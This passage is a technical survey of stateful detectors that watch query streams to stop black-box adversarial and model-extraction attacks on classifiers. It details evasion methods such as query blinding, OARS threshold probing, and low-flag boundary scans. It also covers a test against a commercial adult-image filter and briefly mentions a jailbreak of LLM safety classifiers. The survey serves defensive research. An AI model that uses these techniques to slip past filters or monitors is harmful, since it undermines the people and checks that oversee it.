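The encoder is needed because an attacker can easily defeat a comparison of raw pixels. On a scale from 0 to 1, adding 0.05 to every colour value of a small CIFAR-10 picture makes it slightly brighter but moves it a distance of 2.77 (0.05 × √3,072), which is large for these attacks. Chen and colleagues trained the encoder on pairs of pictures so that its lists of numbers would be close together for a picture and its rotated, shifted or brightened version, and far apart for unrelated pictures.

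They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if they arrived in random order. Averaging over more neighbours allows a higher threshold at the same false-alarm rate, but the benefit levels off at about 50 neighbours. The detector can't flag a new account's first 50 queries, because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison.

Chen and colleagues first tested two attacks that made no attempt to evade the detector. Both had to force a specific wrong label and saw only hard labels. Both always succeeded eventually, but the Boundary Attack triggered 288 detections on average, and NES, which estimates the slope of the decision boundary from random samples, triggered 6,377. An attacker would have needed a new account after each detection. Both attacks averaged 51 queries per detection, so the detector closed nearly every account at the first opportunity.

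At 51 queries per account, however, an attacker can use fewer accounts by choosing an attack that needs fewer queries. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) ran six undisguised attacks against the same detector, and these needed only 2 to 21 accounts on average. Some had an easier task than the attacks in the original tests, because they could use confidence scores or settle for any wrong label. But HopSkipJump, which uses only hard labels and had to produce a specific wrong one, needed only 21. The limit on the size of the alteration was different, so the comparison with 288 is rough. A detector that looks only for near-copies within one account therefore gets weaker whenever someone publishes a more efficient attack.

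### Query blinding

Chen and colleagues also designed attacks against their own detector. In query blinding, the attacker tries to learn a picture's label without sending that picture. The attacker uses a blinding function to turn it into one or more different-looking pictures, then a revealing function to infer the original's label from the answers. In the simplest version, the attacker changes the brightness by a random amount and assumes the label stays the same.

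They tried eight such changes, including rotation, cropping and added noise. They also trained an auto-encoder to produce variants of a picture that differ greatly in their pixels but keep the same label. Another attack sampled points far enough from the picture to avoid detection, trained a small local copy of the model on the answers, and built the adversarial example on the copy. The last column of this table is the number of queries per detection.

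| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Detections | Queries per detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, unmodified | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |
| NES, brightness changes | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 51 |
| NES, larger brightness changes | 43% | 24,500 | 481 | 51 |
| NES, auto-encoder | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 138 |
| Boundary, unmodified | 100% | 14,700 | 288 | 51 |
| Boundary, auto-encoder | 61% | 34,200 | 240 | 143 |
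| Local copy, any wrong label | 14% | 8,192 | 82 | 100 |

Brightness changes did not hide the attack at all, since the detector still flagged one query in 51. The blinded NES attacks used fewer accounts mainly because they took 2 samples instead of 50 for each estimate. Some changes also made the attacks almost always fail. With random noise, NES succeeded in at most 1% of cases. Brightness changes cut the Boundary Attack's success rate to 2%, because the attack sets its step size from earlier answers, which the changes made misleading.

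Only the auto-encoder and the local copy made an account last noticeably longer. The auto-encoder attack would have triggered 12 detections if the detector had compared raw pixels, so the detector's encoder made the attack need about eight times as many accounts.

An attacker could also try to keep a single account by waiting. If the owner stores queries for 100 hours and the attacker somehow knows when the next query would trigger an alarm, pausing 97 times takes more than a year. If the owner instead stores the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the old ones with about 970,000 cover queries. These would cost roughly $1,500 at what Google then charged for its image service, compared with about $20 for the attack if there were no detector.

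### Fingerprints shared by all accounts

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumes that attackers can get as many accounts as they like. Its detector, also called Blacklight, compares each query with earlier queries from all accounts. When it finds a match, it rejects the query instead of banning the sender, which makes a false alarm less serious for a benign user.

A direct comparison would be far too slow. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one photograph from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, with a million others. Blacklight instead reduces each picture to a short fingerprint:

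1. It rounds every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, to steps of 50, so that most tiny changes disappear.
2. It slides a window of 20 consecutive values across the picture, one value at a time. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,053 such windows.
3. It combines each window with a secret random value and applies a hash function, which produces a number that looks random and changes completely if anything in the window changes.
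4. It keeps the 50 hashes that come first in numerical order.

Blacklight rejects a picture if more than 25 of the 50 hashes in its fingerprint match those of a single earlier picture. Changing one colour value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 windows, so the fingerprint usually stays the same. The attacker cannot work out which windows matter without the secret value.

Blacklight detected every attack in tests with five attacks on four collections of pictures. It first flagged a query after 2 to 7 queries, or 19 to 48 for the Boundary Attack. It flagged 62% to 95% of all queries in the Boundary Attack and at least 95% in the others. With flagged queries rejected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The false-alarm rate was below 0.1% on the test pictures, but Feng and colleagues later measured 0.2% with about a million pictures. At that rate, a service that receives 10 million benign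 queries a day would wrongly reject 20,000 of them. The rate probably rises as the store fills up, since each new picture has more chances of an accidental match.

Blacklight needs little storage or computing time. Each fingerprint takes up about 1,600 bytes, so a million of them need less than 2 gigabytes. Blacklight can check a query against 100,000 fingerprints in a few milliseconds, and this time hardly grows as more are stored, because it looks up each hash directly instead of comparing whole fingerprints. The search time in Chen's detector grows in proportion to the number of stored queries.

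Li and colleagues also compared Blacklight with Chen's detector on CIFAR-10. Chen's detector flagged only 1.0% to 1.8% of attack queries, and attackers who continued after each detection succeeded in 78% to 100% of cases. The comparison is a little unfair, because Chen's detector needs 50 earlier queries before it can flag one and then starts again, so it can never flag more than about 2%. It protects a system by making attackers pay for new accounts. Where accounts are nearly free, Blacklight's approach is clearly better.

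PIHA, a third detector, also uses a store shared by all accounts and rejects matching queries. Its fingerprint describes what a picture looks like instead of hashing exact values. The version tested by Hooda and colleagues (whose theory is covered below) blurs the picture slightly, keeps only the hue, adds up the values in blocks of 7 by 7 pixels, and records how each block compares with its neighbours. Brightening every pixel equally doesn't change the hue, so this fingerprint should withstand some of the disguises used in query blinding. In tests by Feng and colleagues, PIHA blocked attacks less reliably than Blacklight. Most unmodified attacks failed against it, but a few succeeded in 14% to 39% of cases. PIHA is also slower. For ImageNet, Hooda and colleagues measured its false alarms on only 100,000 pictures instead of a million because of the computation required.

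### Blacklight's own adaptive tests

Li and colleagues tried several ways to evade Blacklight. In one, the attacker added random noise to every query. As the noise grew, more attacks failed, and Blacklight flagged at least one query in every attack that still succeeded. One flag would be enough if it ended the attack, but Blacklight rejects only the queries it flags, so its protection depends on flagging most of them. Li and colleagues did not report what share of queries it flagged in this test.

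Another attacker stopped at each rejection and waited for the store's daily reset, so the fastest attack would have taken 1,092 days. A third attacker knew everything about Blacklight except the secret random value, and altered each query just enough to stay below the threshold. After 533 queries, the accumulated changes exceeded the limit on how far the picture could differ from the original. Attacks at the time took thousands of queries, so Blacklight seemed safe from this attacker, but two of the attacks that Feng and colleagues later adapted to Blacklight needed fewer than 250 on CIFAR-10.

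Fairly small changes can break up a fingerprint. Suppose noise moves each colour value by about 1.7 units on the scale from 0 to 255. If the values are spread evenly within the rounding steps of 50, about 3.4% of them then round to a different step. If they cross independently, about half of all 20-value windows contain at least one such value (0.966^20 ≈ 0.5), so about half the hashes change and the match falls to the threshold. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so the fingerprints of real pictures are harder to break up than this estimate suggests. But the typical limit on the finished adversarial example in these tests was about 13 units per value, so an attacker could add much more noise than 1.7 units. The noise in Blacklight's tests defeated the attacks mainly because the attacks took tiny steps and needed precise answers. An attack that enlarged its steps along with the noise might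 do better.

### The trade-off between detection and false alarms

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal limit on detectors of this kind. A detector extracts features from two pictures and raises an alarm if the distance between the features is at most τ. With a larger τ, it catches probes that are farther apart, but it also flags more pairs of benign pictures.

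Suppose the attacker adds random noise δ to a picture and sends both versions. The detection rate is then at most

P( ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U / K_L) · M / (1 − α) ),

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the noise, M is the average distance between two benign pictures, and α is the share of benign pairs that the detector would wrongly match. K_U and K_L are the largest and smallest factors by which the feature extractor can stretch the distance between two pictures.

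The proof starts with Markov's inequality, which implies that if benign pictures are M apart on average, at most a share M/t of pairs can be more than t apart. A detector that may flag at most a share α of benign pairs therefore can't set its threshold τ above K_U · M/(1 − α). If the noise is larger than τ/K_L, the features of the two versions are always more than τ apart, so the detector misses the match.

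This is a weak limit in practice. Changing α from 0.1% to 1% moves the right-hand side by less than 1%. In the attacks that Li and colleagues measured on ImageNet, successive queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than unrelated pictures, and at those distances the formula allows perfect detection. It rules out detection only when the probes are about as far apart as unrelated pictures, or farther. Blacklight's fingerprints stop matching at much smaller distances. The proof uses only the average distance between benign pictures, whereas real false alarms come from the few pairs that are unusually close. The formula's α is also a rate per pair, so a service that compares each query with a million stored ones needs a far lower α to keep false alarms per query at 0.1%.

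Hooda and colleagues varied the size of the noise and the threshold for both Blacklight and PIHA. At every noise level, catching more probes meant accepting more false alarms. More noise worsened this tradeoff, and on ImageNet both detectors did badly once the noise's standard deviation exceeded 0.01, or about 2.5 units out of 255.

By adding more noise, an attacker can spread the probes out and stay outside the detector's range, but learns less from each one. Hooda and colleagues used probes with different amounts of noise to estimate the direction in which to alter a picture, and then followed each estimate. Directions estimated with more noise increased the classifier's error less.

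### Attacks that measure the detector's tolerance

Chen and colleagues considered whether an attacker could learn about their secret encoder from the timing of account closures. They estimated that each closed account would reveal about 5.6 bits of information, so reconstructing the encoder would probably take thousands of accounts. But an attacker may not need the encoder, because knowing roughly how far apart two queries must be is enough to avoid being flagged.

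Feng and colleagues built their attack strategy, OARS, on this idea. When a detector such as Blacklight rejects a query, the attacker learns that the query was too close to an earlier one. OARS sends small batches of probes with different amounts of spread and uses the rejections to find the narrowest spread at which the detector rarely rejects them. The attack then samples at that spread and replaces any rejected probe with a new one. It adjusts its step size, and how precisely it locates the decision boundary, in much the same way. The attacker does not need to know which detector is running, or even whether there is one.

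They applied OARS to six existing attacks. NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA (a variant of HopSkipJump that samples fewer dimensions) estimate a slope, and they had to produce a specific wrong label to succeed. Square, SurFree and the Boundary Attack try random directions, and any wrong label counted as a success. In these tests, NES and Square used confidence scores, while the other four used only hard labels. The table gives success rates without and with OARS, measured on 100 pictures with at most 100,000 queries each.

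| Attack | Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | Blacklight, ImageNet | PIHA, CIFAR-10 | PIHA, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0% → 99% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 83% | 14% → 92% |
| Square | 0% → 93% | 0% → 84% | 29% → 99% | 28% → 87% |
| HopSkipJump | 0% → 82% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 76% | 0% → 91% |
| QEBA | 0% → 98% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 95% | 0% → 96% |
| SurFree | 0% → 81% | 0% → 93% | 0% → 67% | 0% → 100% |
| Boundary | 0% → 98% | 0% → 38% | 0% → 90% | 0% → 46% |

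The first number in each pair makes the detectors look stronger than they are, because those attacks gave up at the first rejection. Feng and colleagues also tested a version of the attacks that replaced rejected queries with new random ones but didn't measure the detector's tolerance. In that version, SurFree succeeded against Blacklight in 79% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 71% on ImageNet, so persistence alone can account for much of the improvement in attacks that try random directions. NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA, which estimate a slope, did need the measurement, and never succeeded against Blacklight on either dataset without it.

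The extra cost was modest. NES needed about 900 queries to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 model and 1,540 when Blacklight protected it. At typical prices of $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, the difference is less than a dollar. In the most expensive case, HopSkipJump on ImageNet, the defence added about $18. By this measure, spreading out the probes does lose information, as Hooda and colleagues describe, but attackers can afford the extra queries.

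Feng and colleagues then tried to repair the detectors:

- Loosening Blacklight's definition of a match raised its false-alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, yet every attack still succeeded in more than 63% of cases. The attacks measured the new tolerance and spread their queries further.
- Other window sizes and rounding steps left success rates at 80% or higher.
- Two established picture fingerprints, PHash and Facebook's PDQ, did no better than Blacklight's own. NES succeeded in 99% and 96% of cases.
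- Running Blacklight and PIHA together still let the attacks succeed in 63% to 95% of cases, and two detectors also produce more false alarms than one.

A preliminary test on text gave a similar result. A version of Blacklight for film reviews cut the success rate of a synonym-swapping attack from 100% to zero. An adaptive version of the attack succeeded in 78% of cases, but it changed 20% of the words on average, which a reader might well notice.

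OARS depends on rejections having little consequence for the attacker. Blacklight and PIHA refuse a query but keep no record of who sent it, so an attacker can collect as many refusals as the measurement requires. An owner could make this harder by counting refusals against each account.

### Attackers and defenders that learn

An owner can also hide the rejections. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that gives suspicious queries the second most likely label instead of refusing them, so the attacker gets a normal-looking answer and does not know it is false.

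Their detector also stores the last query it classified as hostile and treats any new query within a certain distance of it as part of the same attack. A program trained by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error guided by a numerical reward, sets a new distance for each query. The program gains reward for intercepting attack queries and loses reward for intercepting benign ones.

The attacker learns in the same way. For HopSkipJump, the program controls how widely the attack samples, how many samples it takes and how far it jumps. If that isn't enough to beat the detector, the program also controls how often and how strongly the attack applies disguises such as rotation. Its reward depends mainly on how close the altered picture gets to the original. An attack like this can adapt to hidden detection, because false answers slow its progress and so reduce its reward.

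Tsingenopoulos and colleagues prove that an attack which ignores such a detector does worse on average than it would without one. They argue that a detector with fixed rules can itself be exploited because an attacker can learn those rules by trial and error. On image classification, they report that their learned attacks outperformed OARS and got past Blacklight without using its rejections, while their own detector fully withstood OARS.

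The last result is less impressive than it sounds, because OARS needs rejections and this detector never rejects a query. The learned attacks were a better test. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues found that these attacks eventually beat detectors with fixed rules, so they recommend that the detector keep learning too. They also assume that only one attack happens at a time. Since the detector compares each query with a single hostile one, two simultaneous attacks could keep it switching between them.

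False answers also hurt benign users more than rejections do. A user whose query Blacklight rejects knows to try again, but a user given a false answer gets a wrong label without warning. Feng and colleagues add that an attacker could detect random labels from the pattern of responses. The defence also causes some of the errors an attacker wants when it mislabels an unaltered picture.

### Newer detectors

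*MalProtect* (2023) applies stateful detection to malware scanners, where the attacker alters a program until the scanner accepts it. When scanners had no stateful detector, a black-box attack evaded them more than 70% of the time on average. The attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time in most cases against earlier stateful detectors, but at most about 18% of the time against MalProtect. Every detector faced the same attack, so the comparison does not show how MalProtect would do against an attack designed specifically to evade it.

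*Query Provenance Analysis*, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025, responds to OARS. Its detector records how each query relates to earlier ones and evaluates the resulting sequence instead of looking for one close match. An attacker who keeps every pair of queries far enough apart still leaves a long chain of related pictures. The paper reports that OARS succeeded about 4% of the time against this detector, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA. The test is adaptive in the sense that OARS adjusts to whatever detector it faces, but it adjusts only the distance between queries. An attack designed to break up the chains would be a harder test.

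*AdvQDet* (2024) still compares pairs of queries but uses a better encoder. It starts from CLIP, a large model trained on pictures and their captions, and tunes it so that any two altered versions of the same picture have similar features. It detected seven attacks more than 99% of the time within five queries, and the paper reports that the tuned encoder also resisted three types of adaptive attack. A better encoder makes it harder to find changes that look large to the detector but leave the classifier's answer intact. The detector still needs a threshold, however, and an attacker can still try to find it.

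### Missed attacks and benign near-copies

None of these detectors can recognise a transfer attack, so Chen and colleagues trained the classifier on adversarial examples made with several other models. This reduced the success rates of two transfer attacks from 74% and 59% to 14% and 16%. The retrained classifier misjudged 15% of unaltered pictures, so the attacks had almost no effect beyond its ordinary mistakes. However, that error rate was 8% before the retraining, so benign users now see nearly twice as many mistakes.

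The detectors also do nothing against an attacker who just wants any picture the model gets wrong. If the classifier is 92% accurate, the attacker can send unrelated photographs and expect a mistake after about 13, and the detectors will find no near-copies among them.

Benign users also send near-copies. Hooda and colleagues point out that stateful defences rely on natural pictures being different enough to tell apart. This is true of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which consist mostly of unrelated photographs, but a fixed camera sends almost identical frames. Blacklight could start rejecting them from the second frame, and Chen's detector could close the account after 51 frames, or about two seconds of video at 25 frames per second. A picture that thousands of people upload causes the same problem if all accounts share a store.

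An owner can safely answer exact duplicates, because an attacker learns nothing from sending the same query twice. Resized or recompressed copies are harder to exempt, because an attacker could disguise probes as such copies. A service that expects video could set a separate limit for customers who send it, but an attacker who signed up as one would get the same limit.

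## Tests that count how often the attacker is flagged

A filter that blocks forbidden content already logs what it blocked and who sent it, which is the simplest record of an attack. Counting these flags doesn't require comparing queries, so an attacker who spreads probes out to escape a similarity detector still adds to the count. Adding cover queries doesn't help the attacker either, because it lowers the share of queries that are flagged but not the number.

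### What a flag costs

A flagged upload can lead to a block-list entry or review by a human moderator, as well as throttling or suspension. Debenedetti and colleagues looked up the rules of two social networks in October 2023. Facebook stopped an account from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let users put up to 1,000 photographs in a single album. X allowed up to 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts for "repeated violations", which the researchers guessed meant five to ten violations.

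They therefore measure an attack by

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where c₀ is the base cost of any query and c_flagged is the added cost of a flag. From the two networks' rules, they estimate that a flag costs as much as 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary queries. The lower figure is easier to justify. If an account on X survives seven flags, it can send about 1,000 posts per flag in three days, but it would need a month to send 10,000.

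The formula gives every flag the same weight, although on Facebook the sixth flag had little effect and the seventh brought a one-day ban on posting. It is still a fair approximation for an attacker who uses up one account after another.

Attacks that use confidence scores do badly by this measure. They usually start from the forbidden picture and alter it until the filter accepts it, so the filter flags every query except the last.

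### Finding a boundary with fewer flags

Suppose an attacker has one picture that the filter allows and one that it blocks, and divides the line between them into 1,024 equal steps. Binary search finds the step containing the filter's boundary in 10 queries. If the boundary is equally likely to be in any step, the filter flags about half of these queries.

The attacker can reduce the number of flags by always approaching from the allowed side. A fine scan moves one step at a time until the filter flags a query, which takes about 512 queries on average but raises only one flag. A compromise is to move in jumps of 32 steps until the first flag, then in single steps from the last allowed point until the second. This takes about 33 queries on average.

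The table gives the total cost of each method, in ordinary queries, for three different costs of a flag.

| Method | Queries | Flags | Flag adds 1 | Flag adds 100 | Flag adds 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 10 | 5 | 15 | 510 | 5,010 |
| Two scans | 33 | 2 | 35 | 233 | 2,033 |
| One fine scan | 512 | 1 | 513 | 612 | 1,512 |

If one flag counts as much as fewer than about 8 ordinary queries, binary search gives the attacker the lowest total. Two scans give the lowest total when a flag counts as much as about 8 to 480 queries, and one fine scan does above that. Debenedetti and colleagues compare the attacker's problem to a well-known puzzle in which someone with only a few eggs has to find the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking.

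### Stealthy versions of existing attacks

Hard-label attacks use queries to measure how far away the boundary is in a given direction, which is the search problem above, and to check whether a particular point is on the blocked side. Scans reduce the number of flags from measuring distances, but not from checks. About half of all checks land on the blocked side, and the attacker could avoid this only by already knowing where the boundary is. A check therefore yields about two bits of information per flag, while a fine scan over 1,024 steps yields ten.

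This changes which attacks are best. HopSkipJump, which needs relatively few queries, uses 93% of them for checks. OPT, an older attack that needs far more queries, uses 98% of them to measure distances, so it gains much more from scans. Debenedetti and colleagues replaced binary search with scans in both attacks and changed HopSkipJump to estimate the boundary's slope the way OPT does. They also added scans to RayS, which needed the fewest queries in their tests. RayS keeps a new direction if it brings the boundary closer, so its scan can stop as soon as the distance has fallen by 10%, often without any query being flagged.

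They tested the attacks on 500 ImageNet photographs and counted a query as flagged if the classifier still gave the photograph's original label. The table shows how many queries each attack needed to reach a median alteration of 8/255 per colour value for RayS, or a median total change of 10 for the others. The figures for the modified attacks are approximations calculated from the ratios in the paper.

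| Attack | Flagged queries | Allowed queries |
|---|---|---|
| RayS, original | 244 | 84 |
| RayS, two scans | 138 | 77 |
| RayS, one fine scan | 103 | 290 |
| OPT, original | 4,975 | 4,756 |
| OPT, two scans | 1,220 | 22,000 |
| OPT, one fine scan | 686 | 1.7 million |
| HopSkipJump, original | 953 | 799 |
| HopSkipJump, two scans | 1,220 | 24,000 |
| HopSkipJump, one fine scan | 610 | 1.1 million |

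RayS with two scans needs fewer flagged queries and fewer ordinary queries than the original, so an attacker should prefer it to the original however much a flag hurts them. The version with one fine scan becomes preferable once a flag hurts the attacker more than about five ordinary queries do.

The other two attacks gain much less. With two scans, both draw more flags than the original HopSkipJump. HopSkipJump with a fine scan draws about a third fewer, but it is worth using only if one flag sets the attacker back more than about 3,300 ordinary queries would. That is within the estimated range for social networks, but a single account making 2,400 posts a day would need well over a year to send 1.1 million queries. Debenedetti and colleagues say these versions are probably impractical. They also prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, OPT's slope estimates need fewer flags than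 HopSkipJump's by a factor that grows with the square of the number of colour values, though the measured reduction was only a factor of 1.5 to 1.8.

The attack would also be harder against a real service than it was in the experiments. Debenedetti and colleagues sent the scan queries in batches but counted them as if they had sent them one at a time. A real attacker has to wait for each answer before sending the next query, because the scan must stop at the first flag. A fine scan also produces long runs of nearly identical queries, which a similarity detector would look for, and the cost formula doesn't account for such detectors.

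Debenedetti and colleagues then attacked a commercial detector of adult images with 200 pictures. To reach a median change of 32/255 per colour value, which is visible but leaves the content recognizable, the original RayS needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. The stealthy version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. The paper reports a 21% increase in total queries, but these counts give 38%. If each account can be used for seven flagged queries, the attacker needs about 12 accounts per picture instead of 25. The detector accepts only whole-number colour values, so a scan has at most 255 steps, which helps limit the extra queries.

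### Attacks for any cost ratio

The stealthy attacks reduce flags with little regard for how many allowed queries this takes. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) argues that this can defeat the purpose. According to the paper, stealthy HopSkipJump sends around a million allowed queries for every 100 flagged ones. If an account on X survives ten flags, the 100 flags use up 10 accounts. But an attacker who opens a new account at each daily posting limit, instead of waiting, would need about 400 accounts for the allowed queries. The 2023 measurements imply only about 185,000 allowed queries per 100 flags, but these would still fill 77 accounts.

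Salmani and colleagues instead count each flagged query as c* allowed ones, and adapt both parts of an attack to that ratio. To find the boundary, they divide the remaining interval in the ratio 1:c* instead of in half, with the smaller part on the allowed side. If c* is 1, this is binary search, and as c* grows it approaches a scan in small steps. In a test with c* = 1,000, the weighted query total was about 2.5 times as high with binary search as with their method.

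They say this division minimizes the expected cost, but they prove only an upper bound on it. In the 1,024-step example, where each flag adds 100, their rule takes about 90 queries and raises 1.7 flags on average, for a total of about 260. That is roughly half the total for binary search but more than the 233 for two scans.

Salmani and colleagues also reduce the flags from checks by moving the centre of HopSkipJump's random samples from the boundary into the allowed region, so fewer land on the blocked side. They then give each of the rarer flagged samples more weight in the estimate. If the filter allows 90% of the samples, one flagged sample counts as much as nine allowed ones.

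Their formula also determines how far to move. When c* is 1,000, the attacker should move far enough that the filter flags only about 0.4% of samples. An equally accurate estimate then takes about 18 times as many samples but costs less than a fifth as much. When c* is 2, the saving is only about 5%. These figures assume that the boundary is nearly flat around the samples, which may not hold for every model.

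Salmani and colleagues applied the changes to four attacks and measured the median alteration each achieved within a fixed budget. With c* = 1,000 and a budget of 250,000 ordinary queries, the median alteration on one classifier fell from 23.7 to 12.3 for HopSkipJump and from 10.0 to 6.2 for CGBA, a newer attack. With c* = 2, these two attacks improved by about 5%, and another, GeoDA, did slightly worse.

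On a different classifier, HopSkipJump's alteration fell from 18.3 to 2.7 at c* = 2, even though the formula predicts almost no saving there. Some other difference between the two versions probably helped, so the reported gains may not all come from handling costs better.

The comparison with stealthy HopSkipJump matters more to defenders. For the same weighted total of queries and flags, all four modified attacks found smaller alterations than stealthy HopSkipJump when a flag counted as 10,000 or 100,000 ordinary queries, and also when only flags counted. An attacker can therefore keep flags low without sending a million allowed queries.

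### How many flags would alert a defender

Eykholt and colleagues object that the stealthy attacks still draw a few hundred flags, which they consider plenty to alert a defender. The commercial test drew only 79, but that was for a single picture. At that rate, an attacker who wanted to get 100 pictures past a similar filter would need more than 1,000 accounts if each lasted for seven flags.

A service's limit on flags should depend on how often its filter is wrong. Suppose an honest user uploads 1,000 photographs and the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of them at random. The user gets one flag on average, and the chance of seven or more is about one in 12,000. If the service restricts users at seven flags, it would wrongly restrict about 80 out of a million such users. With an error rate of 0.5%, about 24% of them would reach seven flags, so the service would have to set a higher limit. Real errors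 also cluster, which would push more honest users over the limit.

A service could account for heavy use by measuring the share of a user's queries that are flagged instead of the number. This would expose the stealthy RayS attack, in which the filter flags about one query in four. But it would miss HopSkipJump with a fine scan, where the share is about one in 1,850, lower than the honest user's share with the 0.1% filter. A limit on total queries would catch that attack, so the service needs to track both flags and total queries.

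Debenedetti and colleagues accept that the value of a stealthy attack depends on the application, and recommend that researchers report total and flagged queries separately so that others can weight each kind to suit their own. Customers use the commercial detector they attacked to find forbidden pictures, so flagged queries give little reason for suspicion, and every query has the same price. In a company network, by contrast, an intrusion detector may send even a single alarm to a human analyst, and the stealthiest of these attacks would still set off far too many.

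*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) describes an attack on language-model safety classifiers that is hard to stop by checking each query on its own but triggers many flags. The paper recommends that defenders also monitor queries in batches.

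## Tests on copying a model through one account

Someone copying a model rarely needs to send anything forbidden, so a monitor that counts flagged queries will find few. Attackers reduce the number of queries they need by choosing inputs that the copy is unsure about, as in active learning. These inputs tend to lie near the target's decision boundaries. Attackers who have few relevant real inputs also send random noise, altered versions of the real inputs, or photographs of unrelated things. Queries chosen in these ways may cluster near a boundary, lie at unusually regular distances from one another, or look unlike anything a customer would send.

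### Counting queries near a boundary

In *Fraternal Twins*, Erwin Quiring, Daniel Arp and Konrad Rieck borrow a detector from digital watermarking. A publisher hides a faint pattern in a picture, and a program such as a media player checks for it. A pirate can keep altering the picture until the program no longer finds the pattern, much as an attacker alters a picture until a classifier changes its label. A pirate can also work out the pattern itself, which corresponds to copying a model, and then remove it cleanly or forge it onto other pictures. Both attacks require finding the boundary between marked and unmarked pictures, so in 2014 Mauro Barni and colleagues proposed that the program count the queries that fall in a narrow strip along that boundary.

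Quiring and colleagues applied this idea to decision trees. Florian Tramèr and colleagues had shown in 2016 how to copy a tree from a commercial service whose confidence scores revealed which leaf had produced each answer. Their attack changes one measurement at a time and uses binary search to find where the leaf ends, so it sends many queries close to the leaf's edges. Quiring's monitor places a strip along these edges and calculates, for each leaf, the share of queries that fall inside the strip. It raises an alarm when the average share over all leaves exceeds 30%.

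On five small public data sets, the unmonitored attack copied every leaf, using between 108 and 9,615 queries. When the monitor blocked the attacker at the first alarm, the attacker had copied 9% to 20% of the leaves. In 25 runs, simulated honest users never finished with an average above 20%, but that is too few runs to rule out a false-alarm rate of 10%.

The attacker then sent 40 cover queries for every extraction query. The cover queries were either made of random values or taken from leaked training data, and the table shows the share of leaves copied in each case before the monitor blocked the attack.

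| Data set | Leaves in the tree | No cover | Random cover | Cover from 10% of the training data | Cover from 50% of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 5 | 9% | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Carseats | 13 | 20% | 46% | 50% | 100% |
| College | 19 | 10% | 8% | 29% | 100% |
| Orange Juice | 59 | 20% | 48% | 46% | 100% |
| Wine Quality | 89 | 11% | 11% | 43% | 100% |

Random cover queries gave the attacker no advantage on the College or Wine Quality datasets. The monitor averages over the tree's leaves, so a cover query weakens the evidence only in the leaf it reaches. Real records reach more leaves than random values, which miss many. On Wine Quality, 10% of the training data is only about 80 wines, and with 160 wines the attacker copied 91% of the tree.

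With this much cover, copying the whole Wine Quality tree would take about 394,000 queries instead of 9,615. For an attacker with half of the training data, five cover queries per extraction query were enough to copy at least 89% of the leaves in four of the five trees. But someone with that much data could train a reasonable tree without attacking the service.

### Testing the distances between queries

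Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, argue that boundary monitors designed for decision trees do not suit neural networks, whose boundaries are much more complicated. Their detector, also called PRADA, instead measures the distances between one client's queries. Distances between random points in a box are nearly normally distributed, and they expected the same of distances between benign queries. But an attacker who makes new queries by moving earlier ones a fixed step produces many nearly equal distances.

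PRADA handles each query in four steps:

1. It finds the distance to the nearest stored query that the model put in the same class.
2. It adds this distance to a single list for the client.
3. It stores the query if the distance exceeds a threshold for that class, so that near-copies do not fill the memory.
4. Once the list has more than 100 distances, it removes any that are over three standard deviations from the mean and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic W for the rest. It raises an alarm if W is below a threshold δ.

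W lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 when the values look normally distributed. The owner uses benign traffic to choose δ, but the test compares each client's values with a normal distribution, not with those of other clients.

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on a classifier of handwritten digits and one of German traffic signs. Three of their four attacks begin with genuine pictures and then switch to altered ones. On digits, these attacks switched after 100 queries and PRADA detected them after 120 to 140, long before the full attack's 1,600 queries. The fourth attack begins with 5,000 pictures of random noise and then searches for boundaries. PRADA detected it after 5,020 queries on signs and about 5,560 on digits. In each case, PRADA detected the attack only after the attacker's behaviour changed.

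There were no false alarms on digits. On signs, one attack escaped when δ was 0.87 or 0.90, because it altered pictures by a large step that happened to produce distances like those between genuine signs. Raising δ to 0.94 caught it after 440 queries, with a reported false-alarm rate of 0.1%. That rate excludes simulated cars that send 30 pictures of each sign as they approach it. These cars set off many false alarms at 0.94, because pictures of the same sign are close together and those of different signs are far apart. An owner with such customers would have to choose between flagging them and missing the attack.

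The reported rates are also per stretch of 50 queries, not per client. At δ = 0.90, PRADA wrongly flagged 0.6% of stretches, which averages about 0.7 false alarms per client over 6,000 queries. False alarms probably cluster, so fewer clients would be flagged than this average suggests, but the share of clients flagged could still be far above 0.6%.

Juuti and colleagues calculated that an attacker would need between 3 and 10 dummy queries for every useful one to make the distances look normal again. One attack on the digit classifier needed 14,274 dummies for 1,600 useful queries. The real numbers may be higher, because the researchers chose suitable distances without finding pictures that would produce them. When they tried to find such pictures by adding noise, the search became impractical after about 50 pictures. The attack with the large step had escaped detection at the lower thresholds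 without any dummies, so an attacker may do better to change how the useful queries are made.

### Comparing queries with the owner's data

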